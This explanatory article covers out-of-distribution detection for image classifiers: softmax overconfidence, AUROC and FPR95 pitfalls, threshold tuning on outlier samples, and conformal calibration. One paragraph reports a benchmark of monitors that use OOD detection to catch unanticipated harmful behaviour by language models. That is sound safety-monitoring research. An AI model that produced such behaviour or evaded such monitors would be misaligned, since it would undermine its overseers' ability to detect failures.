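# Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Codes and Without Tuned Thresholds

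## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the unfamiliar input is usually a picture of something not on the list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but an ordinary one labels each one as some dish. In a self-driving car the same behaviour is dangerous, so a detector should raise an alarm and hand control to the driver.

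Most detectors compute a numerical score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Choosing the threshold is often the hard part, because the unfamiliar inputs needed to set it may not exist yet. One alternative assigns each class a binary string, called its class code, then computes a code for each input and rejects the input if that code doesn't belong to any class.

### Why a classifier always names a known class

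A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1 over the known classes, however strange the input, so there is no probability left for "none of these". They also don't depend on the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10, even though the second set could be read as weak evidence for every class.

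How the probability is divided among the known classes depends on which features the network learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It has to answer "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes airplanes from both. The exponential in the softmax adds to the problem by turning a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits that was given random noise assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

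### Kinds of unfamiliar input

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a new, clear photograph of a dog is ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, formally defines out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any fraction below 1, some region of the input-and-label space holds more than that fraction of the new distribution's probability and essentially none of the training distribution's. Under this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier because no image labelled "car" occurs in the animal data.

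Near-OOD inputs belong to new classes but closely resemble the training data. A photograph of an apple is near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because it shows a single object in much the same style as the training images. Far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits, clearly differ from the training data. The distinction is not always clear. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which new classes were near. They instead grouped the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so the near-OOD label on ImageNet partly reflects that difficulty.

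Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect for the same reason that the airplane could be mistaken for a cat. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, and a detector that measured distance from the training data in that space did barely better than chance.

In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, through blur, lighting or a new camera. Like most of the field, *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues point to medical imaging as an exception, because users may want a model to refuse any image that departs from its training conditions, whatever it shows.

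### The maximum softmax probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a detector can flag every input whose MSP falls below a threshold. This method needs no retraining or extra data.

Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses, and its operator sets the threshold at 0.7. The logits below are invented.

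| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Outcome at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat (ID) | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 | Accepted, correctly |
| Blurred dog (ID) | 1.2, 1.8, 0.3 | 0.310, 0.564, 0.126 | 0.564 | Flagged, wrongly |
| First airplane (OOD) | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.506 | Flagged, correctly |
| Second airplane (OOD) | 4, 1.5, 1 | 0.883, 0.073, 0.044 | 0.883 | Accepted as a cat, wrongly |

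If the threshold is raised to 0.9, the detector rejects both airplanes but still rejects the dog. If it is lowered to 0.55, the detector accepts the dog but also accepts the second airplane. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the second airplane has a higher MSP than the dog.

Li and colleagues think this problem goes deeper than a badly chosen threshold. The MSP measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to name, but a detector must determine whether any known class applies. A blurred dog can leave the classifier unsure which class to name even when one of them clearly applies. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves warned against reading the probability as a confidence. They argued for using it because, whatever its absolute value, it usually ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

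The absolute MSP values vary widely. In their experiments, the average MSP was 56% for photographs of scenes shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10), 72% for scenes shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 91% for the noise shown to the digit classifier. A threshold of 80% would flag a scene with the average score as out-of-distribution but accept noise with the average score. A threshold that works for one classifier therefore can't be relied on for another.

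### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error, a false alarm, where it flags an ID input as OOD, and a miss, where it accepts an OOD input as ID. The usual measures come from binary classification, where one of the two groups must be called "positive". From here on OOD is positive, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss.

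Take 1,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, and a detector that flags 50 of the first group and 80 of the second.

- The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs accepted: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs caught: 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD: 80 of 130, or about 62%.
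- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 70%, and it would change with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test data.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance. This detector is right on 1,030 of 1,100 inputs, about 94%, but one that never flagged anything would score 91%.

### AUROC: all thresholds at once

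Every one of those figures belongs to a particular threshold. To compare scores without choosing one, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold sweeps across its whole range. The area beneath it has a convenient meaning, in which a higher score s marks an input as more likely to be OOD (for the MSP one flips the sign):

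$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{ID}})$$

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly drawn OOD input as more suspicious than a randomly drawn ID input, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. In the table, the two OOD airplanes and the ID cat and dog make four pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The first airplane has a lower MSP than both the cat and the dog, and the second has a lower MSP than only the cat. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%.

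By this measure the MSP did well in its first tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, and 90% for digits against noise. The network's confidence on the noise averaged 91%, but it was mostly higher on the real digits. The MSP has scored lower on larger and harder benchmarks. With ImageNet as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% on near-OOD and 85.2% on far-OOD. The best method they applied to the same network, ASH, removes most of the activity in a late layer and reached 78.2% and 95.7%. Years of refinement had thus added about ten points on far-OOD inputs and two on near-OOD, which partly explains why the MSP is still a standard baseline. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted pictures to the ID data, the MSP's figures fell to 60.8% and 72.3%.

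Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which takes the rarity of OOD inputs into account. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on which group counts as positive. Swapping the groups and reversing the score doesn't change the AUROC, because the same pairs are still ranked correctly.

### FPR95 and its two meanings

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet test sets, defines it this way. In the terms above, FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so lower is better.

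FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", so its meaning depends on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, an early refinement of the MSP, treats ID as positive. Its figure is therefore the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) kept the name but made OOD positive, so its figure is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures can differ greatly.

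A detector might give 900 of 1,000 OOD inputs more anomalous scores than any ID input, and give the other 100 scores distributed exactly like those of ID inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95 of those 100 OOD inputs, so the first kind of FPR95 is 9.5%. To catch 95% of all OOD inputs, the detector must flag half of those 100, and with them half of all ID inputs. The second kind of FPR95 is therefore 50%, while the same detector's AUROC is 95%.

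Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), but papers still differ. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark treated ID as positive, while its successor treats OOD as positive. Two papers from May 2026 also use the name FPR95 for different quantities. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted OOD inputs, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts flagged ID inputs. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check the definition first. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

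### What neither measure settles

A deployed detector runs at one threshold, and the AUROC does not specify which one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. The AUROC was 89.9%. At the threshold that held false alarms to 5%, the detector missed 50.9% of the house numbers. At another threshold on the same curve, it missed 17.0%, but false alarms rose to 19.6%.

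An AUROC can also hide how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves a narrow one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to address this. For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately over all thresholds, then takes the mean of the two. Lower is better, and a narrow gap raises the AUTC. However, rescaling the scores changes the AUTC even when their order stays the same, and like the AUROC, it doesn't pick a threshold.

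FPR95 corresponds to a threshold that someone could use, and ID data alone are enough to find it. But the 95% is a reporting convention. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), an applied study of arc welding, calls it "one arbitrary threshold". At that setting, a system that processes a million familiar images a day would raise 50,000 false alarms. This might be tolerable if each flag only triggers a second automatic check, but unworkable if each one goes to a human. The measures also don't always favour the same detector. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, the AUROC, the error rate at a fixed threshold and the delay before detection diverged on the harder anomalies. It concludes that whoever deploys a detector must first decide which of these matters most.

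## Tuning a threshold on out-of-distribution samples and what it costs

The usual way to set a detector's threshold is to try many candidates on example data and keep the one that best balances false alarms and misses. The examples have to include OOD inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a detector based on statistical tests, notes that ID data are enough to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate but not to trade false alarms against misses.

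### The procedure

For the MSP, or any other score, the steps are these:

1. Collect ID inputs that the classifier did not see in training, and a second set of inputs that should count as OOD.
2. Run the classifier on both sets and record each input's score.
3. Sort the scores and place a candidate threshold in every gap between neighbours. Two thresholds in the same gap give identical decisions, so one per gap is enough.
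4. At each candidate, count the false alarms and misses and turn them into a single figure, usually F1 or accuracy.
5. Keep the candidate with the best figure and apply it unchanged to new inputs.

Suppose six ID pictures have MSPs of 0.62, 0.74, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99, and four OOD pictures have MSPs of 0.45, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.91 (all invented). The detector flags a picture as OOD if its MSP is below the threshold.

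| Threshold | OOD caught (of 4) | False alarms (of 6) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 70% |
| 0.72 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.92 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 70% |

Higher thresholds only add false alarms. F1 is highest at 0.72, while accuracy is the same at 0.72 and 0.60. The tuned threshold also depends heavily on which OOD pictures the engineer found. If the engineer adds two more, with MSPs of 0.89 and 0.90, the F1 at 0.72 drops to 0.60 and the F1 at 0.92 rises to 0.80. The tuned threshold then rises to 0.92, and false alarms increase from one in six ID pictures to three in six, although the classifier and the ID pictures haven't changed.

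### Tuning the score as well as the threshold

Moving a threshold doesn't affect the order of the scores. Many detectors also have parameters that change the order, and researchers have often tuned those on OOD samples too. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector are the best-known early examples.

ODIN modifies the MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

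$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities more for some inputs than for others. Suppose one input has logits 5, 4 and −3 and another has logits 3, 1 and 1. At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.731 and 0.787, so the first looks more likely to be out-of-distribution. At T = 10 they are 0.425 and 0.379, so the second does. The order reverses because the MSP mostly reflects the gap to the closest rival class at low temperatures but depends on every class at high temperatures.

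ODIN also shifts each pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the top probability, and scores the altered image. This tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. ODIN therefore needs values for T, ε and the threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* relies on an OOD dataset to choose all three, with the detector set to accept 95% of ID images. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tried five temperatures from 1 to 1,000 with a handful of values for ε, and kept the pair with the lowest detection error on a validation set.

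The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, works on the network's internal representation φ of an input. It measures the distance from φ to the mean representation μ of each class c:

$$d_c = (\varphi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi - \mu_c)$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the training representations around their class means, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. The score is the distance to the nearest class. The 2018 version computes this score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum, with one weight per layer. The weights come from a regression on ID and OOD images, so the detector has different weights for each OOD dataset, as Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*.

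Both kinds of tuning have four drawbacks. Someone has to collect the samples, their proportion may be wrong, they may not resemble the ones that appear later, and the whole process has to be repeated for each new model.

### Collecting the samples

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, note that realistic OOD data can be expensive or sensitive, and infeasible to gather in many applications. Someone also has to check that the samples don't belong to the classifier's known classes. Zhang and colleagues left 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and 1,305 from a set of scene photographs out of their CIFAR-10 tests because the content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If the OOD samples include pictures of trucks and the classifier was trained to recognise trucks, tuning will favour thresholds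 that reject trucks.

The number of samples matters as well. A miss rate m, measured on n independent OOD samples, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), an ImageNet benchmark with only 655 OOD images, checks how much the miss rate varies with so small a set. It describes 1,000 random draws of 655 images from a larger set of 50,000, with the detector and threshold held fixed. The miss rate averaged 48.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, about what the formula predicts. The standard deviation would be 5 points with 100 images and 11 with 20. Tuning on a small sample adds further error, because the best of many candidate thresholds scores well partly by chance. By comparison, *LLC* (Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues, 2021) reports that one ImageNet baseline needs about 3,000 OOD samples.

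### Getting the mix wrong

Even a perfect sample of OOD inputs can lead to a poor threshold if there are too many or too few of them. For example, Rule A might catch 50% of OOD inputs and raise a false alarm on 2% of ID inputs, while Rule B catches 80% and raises a false alarm on 10%. These rules could be two thresholds on the same score.

| Validation set | Rule | OOD caught | False alarms | OOD missed | F1 |
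|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ID, 1,000 OOD | A | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 ID, 1,000 OOD | B | 800 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 ID, 10,000 OOD | A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 ID, 10,000 OOD | B | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.70 |

Rule A wins when OOD inputs are rare and rule B wins when they are common, although neither rule has changed. For a rule with recall r and false-alarm rate f, on N ID inputs and n OOD inputs, the definition of F1 works out to

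$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f\,N/n}$$

The ratio N/n multiplies the false-alarm rate, so the rarer the OOD inputs, the more false alarms lower F1. The two rules have equal F1 at about 8.8 ID inputs per OOD input. An engineer who tunes on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, which is a natural way to build a validation set, will get an F1 of 0.84 for rule B and 0.66 for rule A. If the deployed system then receives one OOD input for every fifty ID inputs, rule B's F1 falls to 0.24 and rule A would have been the better choice.

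Tuning for accuracy doesn't avoid this problem. On the set with 1,000 OOD inputs, flagging nothing gives 98.0% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for rule A and 89.8% for rule B, so a sweep that maximised accuracy could choose a threshold that flags nothing.

A better approach is to weight each kind of error by how bad it is, but this also requires knowing the proportion of OOD inputs. In the first validation set, switching from rule A to rule B adds 4,000 false alarms and catches 300 more OOD inputs, so the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second set, it adds the same 4,000 false alarms but catches 3,000 more OOD inputs, so a miss need be only about 1.3 times as bad. An operator may know how bad each error is without knowing how often OOD inputs will arrive.

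### Meeting outliers unlike the tuning samples

The samples may also be of the wrong kind. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, built a test for this called OD-test. The standard practice at the time was to fit a detector on ID data and one outlier dataset, then test it on other samples from the same two datasets. OD-test brings in a third:

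1. Train whatever the method needs, such as a classifier, on the source dataset, which counts as ID.
2. Choose one outlier dataset and fit the rejection rule, including its threshold, to separate held-out source images from these outliers.
3. Test the rule on fresh source images and a different outlier dataset, one that played no part in the fitting.
4. Repeat with every allowed combination and average the accuracy.

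The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to small colour photographs, the largest 96 pixels across. Random noise also served as an outlier set. Shafaei and colleagues left out classes that two datasets shared, and balanced ID and OOD images so that guessing would score 50%. Because this mix was fixed, the results do not reflect how common outliers are. They ran the conventional evaluation on all 46 possible pairs of datasets and OD-test on all 308 possible triplets, for a total of more than 10,000 experiments.

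The methods differed greatly in how much they fitted on the outliers:

| Method | What it scores | What it fits on the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier | The image itself | An entire network |
| MSP | The largest softmax probability | A threshold |
| ODIN | The MSP after its two modifications | T, ε and a threshold |
| ScoreSVM | All the logits | A boundary between ID and OOD logits |
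| K-NNSVM | Distances to the nearest training images | A linear boundary |
| Autoencoder | The error in reconstructing the image | A centre and a tolerance around it |
| Deep ensemble | The entropy of five networks' average prediction | A threshold |
| PixelCNN++ | The likelihood of the image under a generative model | A threshold |

The rule for the autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds an image, is two-sided because outliers can be unusually easy or unusually hard to rebuild.

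The direct classifier shows the problem most clearly. It learns to tell the source images from one outlier dataset, and it was nearly perfect when the test outliers came from that dataset, but its accuracy fell to 68% on outliers from a new one. The drop isn't surprising, because a network can separate digits from photographs by colour or texture without learning anything about digits. Shafaei and colleagues plot the other methods' accuracy in both settings but don't give the numbers, and they conclude that two-dataset tests are too optimistic. They also found that accuracy fell quickly towards chance as the images became larger and more realistic.

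OD-test predates ASH and most other current detectors, and its images are far smaller than ImageNet's. Its 68% is best read as a result about fitting an entire network to one kind of outlier. Tuning a single threshold leaves much less room to overfit, though the threshold can still end up too high or too low.

### Validation outliers in later benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, whose OpenOOD v1.5 is now the usual benchmark, object that the early work on ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector used test samples to set parameters. OpenOOD supplies separate validation data. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 ID images held out from the test set and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes absent from the test outliers. For ImageNet, they are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs. Researchers may tune a detector's parameters on these samples but not on the test outliers.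 The benchmark's AUROC needs no fitted threshold. Its version of FPR95 treats OOD inputs as positive, so it uses the threshold that catches 95% of the test outliers, which an operator couldn't find without those outliers.

Although the tuning and test samples differ in class, some come from the same collections. Tiny ImageNet supplies both tuning images and one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, and OpenImage-O supplies both tuning images and one of the three far-OOD test sets for ImageNet. A detector could in principle learn the visual traits of a collection during tuning and score better on the test as a result.

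Lee and Kang measured how much detectors gain in this way. They fitted each detector twice, once on half of the OOD dataset they would test it on, and once on all the benchmark's other OOD datasets. They tested both versions on the same images. The table gives each version's average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks.

| What the fit adjusts | ImageNet, tested on a familiar OOD dataset | ImageNet, tested on a new one | CIFAR-100, familiar | CIFAR-100, new |
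|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| A weight for every feature | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The detector in the top row combines the distance to the nearest class with the spread of the distances to all classes, and has no constant to tune. A detector with a fitted weight for every feature scores almost perfectly on ImageNet when the test outliers come from a dataset used in fitting. Most of that gain disappears when they come from a new dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector does six points worse than the one that uses no OOD data.

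The gap between familiar and new outliers depended on whether the detector's inputs identified which class an image was near. Lee and Kang fitted one detector on the list of an image's distances to every class and another on the same list sorted by size, which hides the class names. With 13 inputs to the fit in each case, the gap on ImageNet was 11.5 points for the unsorted list and 2.3 for the sorted one. One OOD dataset may lie close to the dog classes and another close to the boat classes, so a detector that has learned to flag images near the dogs is of little use for outliers near the boats. Overfitting to individual images can't explain the gap, because the test images were always new. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either. When Lee and Kang gave a detector 13 summary measurements and increased its parameters from 13 to about 140,000, its AUROC on new ImageNet outliers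 barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

For detectors that take a weighted sum of features, Lee and Kang derived the size of the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

Δ is the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of the target OOD dataset, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. Both sides are in standard deviations rather than AUROC. If every OOD dataset lay in the same direction from the ID data, θ would be zero and a fit on some would transfer fully to the rest. On average, cos θ was 0.91 for fits without access to class names and 0.42 for fits with access. Across 274 combinations of network and representation, the predicted and measured gaps correlated at 0.975.

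The result reflects better on OpenOOD's protocol than on the wider practice. When Lee and Kang picked a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set, they found no inflation on either benchmark. But there was little gain to inflate, since the AUROC was 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100 with tuning, against 89.1% and 80.8% without it. The AUROC also ignores the threshold, so their experiment doesn't show how badly a tuned threshold would transfer. OD-test gives more direct evidence on that because it scores accuracy at the fitted threshold.

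### Tuning again for each model

A threshold is specific to one trained network, because typical scores differ between classifiers. Retraining can change these scores even when the classes stay the same. When the classes change, the OOD samples may also become outdated. For example, if the food app's developers add a class for sushi, every picture of sushi in their OOD collection becomes ID.

Mondal and colleagues stress that what counts as OOD depends on the trained model as well as the subject matter, which makes it hard to prepare one tuning set for general use. For example, they tuned ASH on two artificial substitutes for OOD data, random noise and slightly altered ID images. Noise gave the better detector on all five test sets with one ImageNet network, MobileNet-V2, but the altered images were better on four of the five with another, ResNet-50. Although the differences were under two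 points, an engineer who chose noise for MobileNet-V2 would have had no way to know that it was the weaker choice for ResNet-50. Mondal and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors can change with the tuning set.

### When a few relevant samples help

OOD samples can still be useful. If the unfamiliar inputs to the food app are mostly selfies, its operator wants a detector that recognises selfies, and the high figures in Lee and Kang's "familiar" columns are the relevant ones. The samples can also help with unknown outliers. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet results, a detector fitted on four OOD datasets scored 2.5 points higher on the fifth than the untuned one did. Variety helps too, since the performance gap between familiar and new outliers kept shrinking as they added datasets to the fit.

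Mondal and colleagues tuned each of five detectors on OpenOOD's validation outliers and, separately, on classes held out from the training data, which needs no outside samples. On far-OOD inputs for ImageNet and its 200-class subset, the validation outliers gave the higher AUROC in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. On near-OOD inputs, the held-out classes gave the higher AUROC in eight of ten. This pattern makes sense because held-out ImageNet classes resemble near-OOD inputs, while the validation outliers come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. That shared source probably accounts for part of the far-OOD advantage, so the results are better evidence for tuning on samples that resemble the test inputs than for tuning on OOD samples in general.

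A few samples can be enough when the operator knows which inputs the detector gets wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies OOD detection to language models to catch harmful behaviour that nobody anticipated. A Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless text in Swahili, a language missing from its training data. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to that data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much of the harmful behaviour. The samples made Swahili familiar to the detector, without any search for a better threshold. They probably would not reduce false alarms on harmless text in another missing language.

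## Setting the cut-off from in-distribution data alone

The developers of the food app have plenty of food pictures, even without selfies to tune on. They can use the food pictures to set the false-alarm rate in advance, but the miss rate remains unknown.

### The quantile rule

The usual method takes the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs:

1. Set aside some ID inputs that played no part in training the classifier. These form the calibration set.
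2. Score them and sort them from most to least suspicious.
3. Place the threshold so that 5% of them fall on the suspicious side.

With 1,000 calibration images and the MSP as the score, the threshold is the 50th lowest MSP, and the detector flags any input with a lower MSP. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) describe this in *TSRE* as a hypothesis test, in which an input is treated as ID unless its score is extreme enough. The rule needs no OOD samples, but Kusupati and colleagues did not include it among the baselines for their class codes.

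The calibration images have to be new to the classifier because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. A threshold set on training images would usually flag more than 5% of new in-distribution images.

The true false-alarm rate also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration set. The earlier formula for the standard error of a miss rate applies approximately here, with the target rate in place of m. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so the true rate will usually be within 1.4 points of 5%. A system that processes a million familiar images a day could then raise between 36,000 and 64,000 false alarms a day. The margin is 4.3 points with 100 calibration images and 0.4 points with 10,000.

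The arc-welding study *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* instead splits ID validation samples into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong, and treats the errors as stand-ins for OOD data. It then picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct samples flagged. In a simulated production run, the detector triggered retraining at 17 of 53 stages, which cut the labelling work by 67.9% with about the same final performance as retraining every time. But the rule doesn't hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level, and it works only if unfamiliar inputs score like familiar ones that confuse the classifier. That condition can fail, as it does for the second airplane in the earlier example, which the classifier confidently called a cat.

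### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, makes the quantile rule exact for any sample size. Suppose the calibration inputs have scores s₁, …, s_n, with higher scores more suspicious, and a new input has score s. Its conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator of p is one plus the number of calibration inputs that look at least as suspicious as the new input. The detector flags the new input if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate.

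To see why this works, suppose that the new input is also ID. There are now n + 1 ID scores, and the new one is equally likely to be the most suspicious, the second most suspicious, and so on down to the least. If there are no ties, p is therefore equally likely to take each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. It follows that

$$P(p \le \alpha \mid \text{ID}) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

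where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only raise p, so they never push the false-alarm rate above α.

The added 1 counts the new input, and it matters when n is small. With 20 calibration inputs and α = 5%, a detector that used the plain fraction of calibration scores would flag any input that ranked first or second among the 21. Its false-alarm rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests for shifts in tables of data, derives the general bound that the false-alarm rate of a plain quantile can exceed the target by up to 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration inputs, the difference is negligible.

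This example uses the four inputs from the first section and nine calibration pictures with invented MSPs of 0.58, 0.66, 0.79, 0.85, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. A low MSP suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, so for each input we count the calibration MSPs at or below its own.

| Input | MSP | Calibration MSPs at or below it | p-value | Outcome at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat (ID) | 0.936 | 5 | 0.6 | Accepted, correctly |
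| Blurred dog (ID) | 0.564 | 0 | 0.1 | Flagged, wrongly |
| First airplane (OOD) | 0.506 | 0 | 0.1 | Flagged, correctly |
| Second airplane (OOD) | 0.883 | 4 | 0.5 | Accepted as a cat, wrongly |

The second airplane's p-value of 0.5 means that about half of ID pictures look at least as suspicious as this one, not that it has a 50% chance of being ID. With nine calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so a detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate would never flag anything. A 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration inputs, a 1% rate at least 99 and a 0.01% rate at least 9,999.

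### What the guarantee assumes

The argument needs the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a new camera breaks it, and the guarantee no longer holds. The developer must also choose the score without using the calibration data. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, includes this requirement in its definition of the p-value.

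Successive video frames aren't exchangeable, since each one resembles the last. The steps in a robot's trajectory have the same problem because each depends on the steps before it, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories instead of single steps. Ten recorded trajectories of 100 steps each therefore count as ten calibration examples, too few for a 5% false-alarm rate.

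Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the true rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on robot control, gives the example of a detector calibrated to 10% whose true rate is at most 10% with probability 60% and at most 12% with probability 90%.

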